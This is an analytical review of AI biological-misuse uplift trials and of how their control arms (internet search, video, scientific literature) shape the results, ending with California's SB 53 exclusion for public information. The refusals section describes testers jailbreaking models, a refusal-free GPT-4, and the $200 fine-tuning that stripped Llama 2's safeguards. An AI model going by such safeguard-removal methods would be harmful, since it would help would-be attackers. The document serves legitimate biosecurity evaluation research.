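Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored accuracy out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI cautioned that these might partly reflect that models tend to write long answers, while a person who finds a detail online doesn't always write it down.

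None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The correction requires stronger evidence for each result, because testing many outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. It also questioned whether the usual standard for significance suits this kind of research. Scientists normally guard against false alarms, but in a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model, a missed alarm may do far more harm. "Not significant" is therefore a poor summary of the expert data, which suggest a modest benefit but are too weak to establish it.

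The controls did fairly well with internet search alone. OpenAI reported that dangerous material was easier to find online than it had expected, and participants with GPT-4 didn't rate the tasks as any easier than the controls did. Internet search was therefore a strong baseline, at least for tasks that mostly required people to find and write down published methods.

### Large gains on written questions

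By 2026, AI appeared to produce large gains over a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming work, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks over two months, alternating between AI and no AI from task to task. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding and long-form tasks, and the researchers assigned each person to one condition.

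The control arm could use ordinary internet search and other information sources but no language models. Controls searched through Google's "Web" tab to avoid the AI-written summaries at the top of the normal results. The researchers tracked every call to a model on their own platform. They couldn't rule out that someone had opened a chatbot elsewhere, but they thought it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for hourly pay and earned nothing extra for good answers. Any cheating would have raised the control scores and made the uplift look smaller. The pay arrangement may also have lowered the control scores and made the uplift look larger, since people with no stake in the answer have less reason than a real attacker to keep searching.

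Participants in the AI arm could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could check one model's answer against another's. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report.

Zhang and colleagues base their headline result on an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the lower bound would be a large effect. The gap was widest on a programming task, where the AI arm scored 77.8% and the control arm 16.7%.

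The control arm scored only 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where a participant has to pick out all the correct statements from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct set. With n statements, blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 6.3% for the shortest lists (four statements) and 0.1% for the longest (ten). The control arm's score lies within that range, so search may have added almost nothing on this test. The controls' scores also stayed mostly flat as they spent more time on the tasks, while the AI arm's rose on most of the task sets.

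Scores this low can exaggerate a ratio, but strict marking doesn't fully explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also counted the changes needed to turn each answer into the correct one, which gives credit for near misses, and the AI arm did better on that measure at every checkpoint.

A bigger reason for caution is that ten people produced the written results, however many questions each answered. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability between the arms, but it also means the controls had used AI on their previous task and would use it again on the next. Some may have put less effort into searching than people who never had access to AI.

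Better models very likely explain part of the difference between the results, which were −0.22 points in RAND's exercise, +0.88 for OpenAI's experts and 4.16 times in 2026. But the results can't show how fast models improved, because they are on three different scales and the tasks and people changed too. OpenAI asked for methods that a decent searcher can find on the web, while the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting, for which a search engine is much less useful. Only a trial that gave old and new models to similar people on the same tasks could separate the progress of the models from the change in tasks.

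### How refusals change the comparison

The AI arm doesn't always get much help from AI. In RAND's exercise, one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it turned to the internet. One team told the researchers that it had "defaulted to using Google instead". An AI arm like this is close to a second control arm, so we should expect little difference between the two. The other model refused less often, but its teams lost time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers.

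RAND responded by adding a team skilled in jailbreaking, which produced the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. After reading the chat logs and consulting the team, RAND attributed the team's biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers rather than to the model. The plan's score may also be too high, because only four specialists assessed it, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

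To limit refusals, OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students got the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts' (the counts include a few technical errors). The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. That may be because they knew enough to ask better questions or because their model refused less often, and the trial's results can't separate these explanations.

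Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants in the AI arm gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that most participants "reported little difficulty". A participant who never mentioned safeguards may have got past them easily or never asked anything that a model would refuse. Either way, refusals don't seem to have hindered participants in this arm much.

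| Study | What the control arm could use | Refusals in the AI arm | Difference from the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | English-language internet; no dark web or print | Frequent with one model, easier to get around with the other | −0.22 on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI, experts | Internet and own knowledge; no generative AI | Almost none, by design | +0.88 out of 10 for accuracy |
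| OpenAI, students | Same as the experts | In about 10% of conversations | +0.25 out of 10 for accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet and other sources; no language models | Little sign of difficulty | Odds ratio of 4.16 for accuracy |

Whether a trial should test a model with its refusals intact depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A company that will release a model only through its own website, with safeguards, can reasonably test the version that users will get, provided that participants have the time and skill to try jailbreaks. The result then describes the model and its safeguards together. A company that plans to publish the weights can't count on refusals, because further training can remove them. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of the training that removed Llama 2's safeguards at $200. A trial of an open model should therefore compare search with the version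 without refusals.

A null result is especially easy to misread here. If a model refuses most requests and its users do no better than people with Google, the model may be dangerous but well safeguarded, or it may know nothing useful. The control arm can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by reading the chat logs, as RAND did, or by adding an arm with a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

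### Is internet search a good default?

There are strong practical reasons to use internet search as the control. It costs almost nothing to provide, whereas a mentor has to be paid by the hour, and participants already know how to use it. It also addresses the objection that discredited the 2023 studies, which was that people could have found everything on Google.

Researchers also like a common control because it should let them compare studies, but the studies so far are less comparable than the shared label suggests. RAND prohibited printed material, while Zhang and colleagues let controls use other sources besides the internet. The studies differ more in time. OpenAI's controls spent half an hour on a task, while RAND's teams of three had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. These are different baselines, even if both count as "internet-only". A report should give the time limit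 and the rules for sources along with the name of the control.

A control arm limited to internet search is often weaker than a real attacker without AI. A serious group could buy books, pay for journals, recruit a biologist and take as long as it liked. Such a group would do better without AI than the control arm did, so a trial against search will tend to overstate what AI adds for it. The trial can also understate what AI adds for a lone amateur. OpenAI found that its student group, with a median age of 25, was more educated and experienced than it had intended, and a less able person might get less out of a search engine than these students did.

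An internet-only control is also a poor match for how people now work. About half of the students in OpenAI's trial already used language models every day, and that was before February 2024. Students like these, working without AI for a study, are not equivalent to people who never had it.

These weaknesses affect positive and negative results differently. When novices with AI far outscore novices with search, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the result shows that AI adds something to search on those tasks, but not that it would help an attacker who has more than search. A convincing finding of no gain over search would usually tell us more, because an attacker with better resources should need the model less. An exception may be a trained biologist who can use answers that a novice can't judge. None of these desk-based studies has produced a convincing null result. RAND's came closest,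 but its control arm had only four plans and its model repeatedly refused to answer.

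## Internet search as the control in laboratory trials

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues avoided the small control arm and model refusals that weakened RAND's null result. It had 76 controls, and its AI arm used models without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had to do the laboratory work by hand, so someone who found perfect instructions online could still fail.

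Hands-on trials are rare. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the UK's AI Security Institute, and say the existing studies had ten or fewer participants, ran for short periods, or both.

### What the controls could use

The researchers wrote down in advance what "the internet" meant.

| Resource | Rule for the control arm |
|---|---|
| Search engines, including image search | Allowed |
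| Ordinary websites such as Wikipedia, YouTube and suppliers' pages | Allowed |
| Scientific databases and preprint servers | Allowed |
| Online courses and open textbooks | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums and social media | Reading only, with no posting, commenting or voting |
| Chatrooms, messaging apps and email | Barred |
| AI tools, including AI summaries in search results | Barred |

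Apart from its access to AI, the AI arm followed the same rules. (Four controls later reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.)

The control group could use sources a novice might plausibly find, but not those that would have let another person help in real time. Controls could therefore read answers to other people's questions but not ask their own, while everyone in the AI arm could ask the AI. Outside the trial, a novice can post a question on a forum and wait for a reply, even without AI. Any benefit from being able to ask questions is thus counted here as uplift from AI.

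Controls were also short of time. They could search only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. That left 156 hours for reading and laboratory work combined, whereas a determined person outside the trial would presumably read in the evenings too.

In other ways the baseline was generous. Every participant worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from an inventory, which included some items that were useless for the tasks. Nobody had to buy equipment, find premises or avoid suspicion. The researchers provided no protocols, and no training beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to AI tools, which both arms took before randomization. For each task, they gave participants a goal and a standard to meet, and allowed unlimited attempts.

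The control arm's results also depend on who took part. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. On a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the study, the controls averaged 115.5, about one standard deviation above the population average of 100. Among controls, each additional standard deviation on that test was associated with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture. The baseline therefore describes how bright students from the Boston area performed when given a search engine and free use of a laboratory.

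### How the internet-only arm did

In the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, 6.6% of the controls succeeded, against 5.2% of the people with AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. The trial is therefore fairly convincing evidence against an increase of ten or fifteen points, at least for novices like these on this workflow with models from mid-2025. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because that would add only 6.6 points, which is within the interval.

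The results on individual tasks look better for AI. Active Site reports higher success rates in the AI arm than in the control arm for cell culture (69% against 55%), handling small volumes of liquid (82% against 78%), virus production (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%). The control arm did better only in cloning, by 18% to 16%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though one more success in the AI arm would have made the cell culture difference significant.

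The cell culture comparison changes somewhat if it leaves out people who quit or missed too many sessions. Among the 64 people in each arm who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. A persistent attacker may resemble this group more than the full one. But people chose whether to keep attending, so randomization no longer fully protects against other differences between the arms.

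The control success rate also depends on the length of the trial. The researchers estimated that half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31 and half of the controls by day 45. The control rate would have been below 50% if the trial had lasted six weeks, and might have been higher than 55.3% if it had run longer than it did. An attacker with a few more weeks could perhaps succeed with the internet alone.

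Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The researchers conclude that uplift above roughly 2.6 is unlikely.

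A ratio of 1.42 would add about three percentage points to the control group's success rate on the core sequence and about 23 to its rate on cell culture. The estimate fairly summarizes which way the evidence leans, but multiplying it by an arbitrary control success rate would not give a reliable forecast.

AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the control arm on 21 of them. But the steps are not independent, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so an early lead carries into later steps. In a separate, more informative analysis of how far each person got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

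### The baseline the planners expected

To decide how many people to recruit, Hong and colleagues had to guess how each arm would do. They assumed that 18.8% of the controls, or about 14 people, would complete the core sequence, but only five did.

| Task | Controls, assumed | Controls, observed | AI arm, assumed | AI arm, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
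| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners were badly wrong about cloning and virus production but almost exactly right about how the controls would do at cell culture. Yet Hong and colleagues write in the paper's discussion that control success at cell culture was "much higher" than anticipated, even though it was close to the 53% in their own calculation. The remark makes more sense as a comment on the common belief that novices can't learn this sort of work without a mentor, since more than half of the controls learned cell culture from the web.

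The planners also misjudged which tasks AI would help with. They allowed for a gain of only five points in cell culture, where the observed difference was 13.5 points, and a gain of 27 points in cloning, where AI users did slightly worse than the controls.

Other people also overestimated both arms. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% for the controls and 27% for the AI arm. These were too high by a factor of about two for the controls and five for the AI arm.

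The control group's low success rate on the main outcome made the trial less sensitive. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned for 90% power, but they had assumed a much larger effect.

One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a post about the trial's lessons, METR (2026) counts the control result among the main contributions, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do. The post also says that the results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. METR argues that policymakers could now better interpret an uplift of 15 points in a later trial. That seems right, since 15 points would more than triple the number of people who finish from a 6.6% baseline, but in cell culture would barely exceed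 the difference already observed.

One control arm can serve several AI arms, as long as researchers assign everyone at random at the same time. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for the same recruits is fairly simple. Comparing next year's AI arm with the 2025 controls would save money, but the two groups would not have been randomly assigned at the same time. Any difference might come from the model, more capable students, a better-organized laboratory or changes to the web.

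### What the transcripts change

In the core sequence, more people completed virus production with AI than without, 14 against nine, but fewer finished all three tasks. Five of the nine controls who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with only four of the 14 people with AI. This suggests that cloning kept more people in the AI arm from finishing the sequence, though the numbers are very small.

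For the cloning task in this trial, people first had to select the right pieces of DNA from a set and choose a method for joining them, which they could do at a desk. They then had to join the pieces by hand. By the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Clumsiness or inexperience in the lab seemed the obvious explanation.

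*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that suggests a different explanation. The team read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people coded as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 whose plan could have worked.

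Twelve of the 29 workable plans succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the manual part. If all 56 plans had been workable, the rate would have been 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, since people who chose unworkable plans might also have done worse at the manual part. They conclude that mistakes by the models may partly explain the low uplift.

None of this changes the trial's result, in which 12 people with AI and 14 controls completed the cloning task, but it does change what the result implies about the future. If manual skill had been the limit, a better model would have helped little, and AI could have stayed nearly equal to internet search for years. Bad advice is easier to fix, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did.

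If a newer model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded by hand, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the controls. The gain over internet search would have been 14 points without any improvement in manual skill. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who needed the newer model to get a workable plan may have been less skilled at lab work. It also covers only one task in the sequence. Still, it is large enough to make a null result from mid-2025 a poor guide to the effect of models in late 2026.

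The counts also can't show where AI helped and where it hurt without the number of controls who had workable plans. At least 14 did, because 14 succeeded. If controls with workable plans succeeded at the hands-on work 41% of the time, about 34 controls had such plans, compared with 29 people in the AI arm. In that case, searching the web was the better way to plan. If their hands-on success rate was higher, fewer controls had workable plans, and the AI arm may have planned better but executed worse. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they relied on coding that turned out to be too lenient.

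### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial, which staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory published in December 2025. Ten employees without laboratory experience had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The five controls could consult papers, suppliers' protocols, blogs and anything else online except AI. The other five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1.

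On the first attempt, one control and three people with AI completed all three days of work. After those who had failed tried again, the totals rose to three controls and four people with AI. Laboratory tests then confirmed that two controls and three people with AI had made the intended product.

Between the attempts, an expert briefly guided participants in either arm who were stuck, so the control arm had more than the internet. The gap fell from 40 points to 20 after the second attempt, as one would expect if the guidance and practice helped people without AI most. With five people per arm, the change could equally be chance. The first attempts are closer to an internet-only comparison, though the experts were available then too.

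The researchers concluded that a good task has high "resolution", meaning that very few or no controls can complete it. They argue that if most controls succeed, the experiment can't find uplift even when it exists. This is nearly right for a pilot of this size. With five people per arm, even if everyone in the AI arm completed the task, the difference would be statistically significant only if at most one control succeeded.

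Larger trials aren't so constrained. If 60% of controls succeed, AI could still raise the success rate by up to 40 points, and a trial with a few hundred participants could detect a 20-point increase. The results of Hong and colleagues show the drawback of making the task very hard instead. Five controls completed the core sequence, so about 13 people in the AI arm would have had to finish for a significant result. If no controls had finished, five would have been enough. A harder task therefore makes each success in the AI arm stronger evidence of uplift, but a task that nearly everyone in both arms fails reveals little about what AI adds.

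To make controls fail more often, the Los Alamos team suggests adding obstacles such as tight time limits, missing ingredients or mislabeled samples, which might be hard to diagnose without AI. The risk is that researchers will pick obstacles because AI is likely to overcome them, which would build the uplift into the task. An obstacle is easier to defend if the attacker being simulated would face it, and the same team insists that the task should match an explicit threat.

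Their other, more useful proposal is to split a procedure into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing the previous one. Researchers can then measure the control group's success rate on each segment and see whether internet search is already enough for, say, the manual work but not the planning.

### Video as part of the baseline

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The researchers suggest that demonstration may work better than text for teaching skills such as sterile technique or judging cell health by eye. People usually learn such skills by watching someone who has them, and a video lets a novice do some of that without an expert present.

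The ranking slightly favors YouTube over AI, because people in the AI arm could choose among models from three companies, and those who found AI most helpful may have split their votes. Participants with AI also used it more often than any single website. But their opinion of it fell over the weeks, while the controls became more confident that AI would have helped them, perhaps because people without a tool imagine it to be better than it is.

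Video may also have improved the controls' results, though the evidence is weak. Controls who searched YouTube more often tended to succeed at cell culture more often (odds ratio 1.62 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.67). In the AI arm, the odds ratio was 1.08. Participants in that arm may have learned from AI some of what the controls learned from video, but the difference between the arms could easily be due to chance. Keen participants may also have both watched more videos and done better work, whether or not the videos helped.

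Since both arms had YouTube, the comparison between them can't show what it contributed. It does affect how much room is left for AI. Suppose a fraction *v* of novices would succeed with the web alone, and AI rescues a fraction *a* of the rest. Then:

uplift in percentage points = (1 − *v*) × *a*

In cell culture, *v* was 0.553 and the difference was 0.135, so *a* was about 0.30. If good videos didn't exist and only 10% of controls had succeeded, the same rescue rate would have produced a difference of 27 percentage points instead of 13.5, and a ratio of 3.7 instead of about 1.25. On this account, the models helped moderately, and a strong baseline made their help look small.

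In many laboratory tasks, video and AI may help with different steps, rather than substituting for each other as that argument assumes. Cloning required a workable plan and then competent manual work, so the chance of success is roughly the chance of having a workable plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 40% to 80%. If novices have only text to learn from, and 20% of those with a workable plan can carry it out, AI raises overall success from 8% to 16%. If videos raise that 20% to 50%, AI raises overall success from 20% to 40%. AI doubles the success rate in both cases, but adding video to the baseline increases the uplift from 8 to 20 percentage points.

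Written protocols, by contrast, presumably reduce how much AI can help with planning. If a supplier's website already gives a beginner a complete and correct plan, AI has little to add. If the novice has to adapt general instructions to unfamiliar materials, as in the cloning task, a good model can help more, but a bad one also has more opportunity to mislead.

Neither trial had a second control arm limited to text, so neither could measure the effect of video. This makes the 55% success rate in cell culture hard to apply to other procedures. Cell culture is routine in ordinary laboratories, and people tend to film routine work. For a procedure that few laboratories perform, there may be no good video, and novices without AI would probably do worse. Novices with AI might do worse too, if they know what to do but have never seen anyone do it.

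## Textbooks and scientific literature as the control

Many skeptics argue that a model can't make an attack more likely if everything it tells the attacker is already public. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took this view in January 2024, writing that language models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet, and so don't significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon (quoted in Peppin, Reuel et al., *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024).

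AI companies also defend particular conversations by saying the information was already public. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star, gives two examples. Google said its biologists had judged the information in some alarming transcripts from an older Gemini model to be publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said that a physician in India, whom police accused of plotting an attack, had sought information already accessible online. That may be true, but he used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reply doesn't show how far he would have got without it.

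### The premises of the already-public argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The information exists in published form.
2. The attacker can find it.
3. The attacker can recognize it as correct.
4. The attacker can combine the pieces into something usable.

If all four premises hold, and the attacker would take no longer without the model, the model adds nothing. The companies' replies support only the first premise.

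Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker using published sources has a 70% chance of getting through each of the last three steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If a model raises each chance to 90% without supplying any unpublished facts, the overall chance more than doubles, to about 73%.

### A threat that nobody had published

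For well-known pathogens and standard laboratory methods, the information mostly exists in textbooks and scientific literature. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tested a case where it didn't. He had co-written a 299-page report on a new kind of biological threat, and he ran a small trial before the report came out on December 12, 2024.

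Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who didn't know about the report, and gave them one hour to predict the consequences of the scenario it examined. He randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search and two to use web search alone. Each answer was scored out of 100 using a rubric based on the report. For comparison, Esvelt also scored the most relevant article already online (a magazine piece from 2010) and two summaries that models wrote after he questioned them himself.

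| Answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Web search only (mean of two people) | 43.5 |
| Web search and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mean of ten people) | 28.5 |
| Magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Two people are far too few to establish how well biologists do with a search engine, so the 15-point gap between the groups means little. The gap between 28.5 and 80.2 is more interesting. Most participants accepted the model's first claims, including a wrong one that led them away from the danger. Esvelt kept asking the model for examples and telling it to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. He tried not to give hints but concedes that some may have slipped through, and he knew which tangents to avoid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the grading and may have favored its own summary.

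In this case the first premise was false, yet there was no sign of uplift. The model could work out most of an unpublished conclusion, but only for someone who already knew it. Esvelt warns that later models may do the same for experts who don't already suspect the conclusion, and eventually for unskilled users.

The result also depended on when Esvelt ran the trial. If it had taken place after December 12, the control group could have found the report and copied its conclusions. Measured uplift would probably have been lower, even though the threat had become easier to learn about.

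Cases like this are rare because few people know of a serious threat that is unpublished but can soon be discussed openly. For AI tools that specialize in biology, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest a method that is easier to repeat in the conference version of their paper, which is to train a model only on data from before a certain date and then test it on problems that go beyond that data.

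### Finding, judging and combining

Even professionals have trouble finding the right papers. In the user research for *HiPaper* (2026), a tool for sorting academic literature, one researcher said that only "two or three" search results would be what they wanted. Another complained that keyword searches turned up strange papers. A novice also has to know what to search for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, told the Times that the chatbot was answering "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

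Experts can fail at this step too. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to be hard for virologists with internet access. The virologists may have failed to find answers that were online, or nobody may have written those answers down in a usable form, and the score alone can't show which.

A novice may struggle to recognize correct information in either the literature or a model's answers. Someone reading papers may not know which method is out of date, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. But a novice using a model also has to judge its answers, and a wrong answer can look just as confident as a right one. Esvelt's participants had graduate training and were still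 misled. The Times describes an 8,000-word protocol from Google's Deep Research that a scientist considered partly inaccurate but still potentially of significant help to someone with bad intentions. That may be true for a trained biologist who can spot the errors, but a peer-reviewed paper could well be the more reliable source for a beginner.

*HiPaper*'s participants were most wary of AI for interpreting and synthesizing papers, the tasks where people worried about misuse expect it to help most. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes the concern as AI helping a non-expert turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action."

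Anthropic has tested this in trials that gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. The controls had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher scores and found far fewer critical failures in them. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the 2.53× figure mentioned earlier to these trials. The result is good evidence that internet access isn't enough for people to use the information online, but it can't show whether Claude helped them find, judge or combine that information.

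In some cases published information does seem to be enough. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols, and found no evidence of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The pilot was too small to rule out a benefit from AI, but the argument that AI adds little to what is already public may be right for routine methods.

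### Three literature controls

McCaslin and colleagues observe that even a control arm with basic internet access leaves researchers many choices. "The published literature" can mean at least three sets of resources.

| What the controls get | What they still have to do | What AI's advantage over them may include |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages, including free textbooks and preprints | Find, judge and combine sources | Help with all of these, plus knowledge from sources the controls can't open |
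| Paid journals and specialist databases as well | Find, judge and combine sources | Help with all of these |
| A packet of relevant papers chosen by experts | Understand the papers and combine them | Mainly explanation and synthesis |

The internet-only controls described earlier are mostly of the first kind, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues they also had public databases. Adding paid journals would test more fairly whether a model adds to the literature as a whole. Anthropic says that models' training data includes scientific papers and books. If some of those texts cost money, a model may pass on material that control participants limited to free sources can't read. An attacker who can afford a subscription would gain less from that than the trial suggests. Textbooks are generally available online too, so a rule about paid sources may matter more than a rule against print.

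The expert packet removes the work of searching. To isolate the effect of explanation and synthesis, researchers should give the packet to both arms and AI to only one. Otherwise, the AI arm still has to find the papers that the controls received for free. A trial with four groups could measure both kinds of help. With invented success rates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
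| Web search | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Web search and packet | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

People given the packet still gain 20 points from AI, which must come mostly from explanation and synthesis. The other 10 points of AI's original advantage disappear when nobody has to search, so they are a reasonable estimate of its help with retrieval. However, a packet can also make AI's explanations more or less useful.

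The closest evidence from misuse research is the long virology exercise by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier. Both arms had the key paper, and AI produced no measurable gain. That fits the idea that much of AI's help is in finding information, but a single flawed exercise can't establish it.

Outside misuse research, *Connecting the Dots* (2026) used a similar design to test a reading tool. Engineering students at the University of Pennsylvania all read the same research paper, some in an interface with AI-generated links between parts of the document. The researchers measured quiz scores, reading time and mental effort. Since everyone was given the paper, a difference between the groups couldn't come from how well students found it. The study recruited 56 students but used 38 in pilots to adjust the quiz and procedures, leaving 18 for the official sessions. A misuse trial with a packet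 would need similar piloting and many more people.

When experts choose ten papers out of thousands for the packet, they also tell participants which approaches are worth reading about and which sources to trust. This gives the control group some expert help that an attacker with only the literature wouldn't have. So even if people with AI do no better than people with the packet, the model may still be giving novices help that would otherwise require an expert. Compiling a packet on a real weapon would also be dangerous, so researchers would have to use a harmless task that requires similar reading.

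### Peppin and colleagues' critique, and the replies

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on AI and biological risk in December 2024. For language models, they saw the key question as whether AI improves access to information beyond what is already easily available. They found four relevant studies: the MIT class exercise by Soice and colleagues, the trials by RAND and OpenAI, and a brief report by Anthropic of "minor uplift" from Claude 3. They concluded that the language models then available didn't meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone.

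That summary was fair, but it reads a little too much into weak evidence. According to the caption of their table of studies, every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk. But the table lists the statistical significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and in RAND's exercise the teams with a model scored slightly lower than the controls. More importantly, the trials by RAND and OpenAI were too small to rule out a benefit.

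Their other main point was that information is only one part of an attack. They knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later steps, such as laboratory work, and recommended studying the whole sequence of steps.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* replies that the paper was soon out of date. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level, and Anthropic published its planning results the following month. Anthropic's trial is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own judgment against the claim that models give no more help than the internet, but it used a newer model and tested only written plans. Anthropic called its decision to add safeguards precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

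Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue against taking reassurance from the later steps. They say that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to put into words) and may create a false sense of security.

In the 2025 version, Peppin and colleagues noted that newer reasoning models raised questions about laboratory troubleshooting. They also wrote that treating their findings as a dismissal of the risk "would be irresponsible." Their conclusion about information no longer holds for planning tasks. Their caution about the later steps has more support, since Hong and colleagues found no significant gain on the main outcome of their laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models.

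### Public information in California's SB 53

California has written a version of the already-public argument into law. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summaries of their assessments, so the definition of that term determines which risks those documents must cover.

One such risk in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the act, is that a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from a model's answers when the same information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation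 model, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this exclusion among the amendments to the bill.

A developer therefore can't invoke the exclusion just because last year's chatbot gave the same answer. In that respect the exclusion resembles a control arm without AI, but it's less clear which literature control it resembles. A free web page is clearly publicly accessible, but a paywalled journal article may not be. A packet of papers is harder to classify, because each paper may be public while the selection isn't. The act's definitions don't explain "substantially similar form."

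Read broadly, the exclusion covers a step-by-step plan if every fact in it appears somewhere in the literature. This requires only the first premise of the already-public argument, that the information exists. A narrower reading requires the plan itself to be available in roughly that form. That also accounts for the work of combining the facts, but not for whether an attacker could find the plan or recognize that it was correct.

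Interactive help fits the exclusion worst. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened to a model, ask for the likely cause, try its suggestion and report the result. A textbook may contain every fact the model uses, but it doesn't cover that person's experiment. Anthropic similarly says that a website can't provide real-time assistance. A developer could still break the conversation into separate facts and argue that each one is public.

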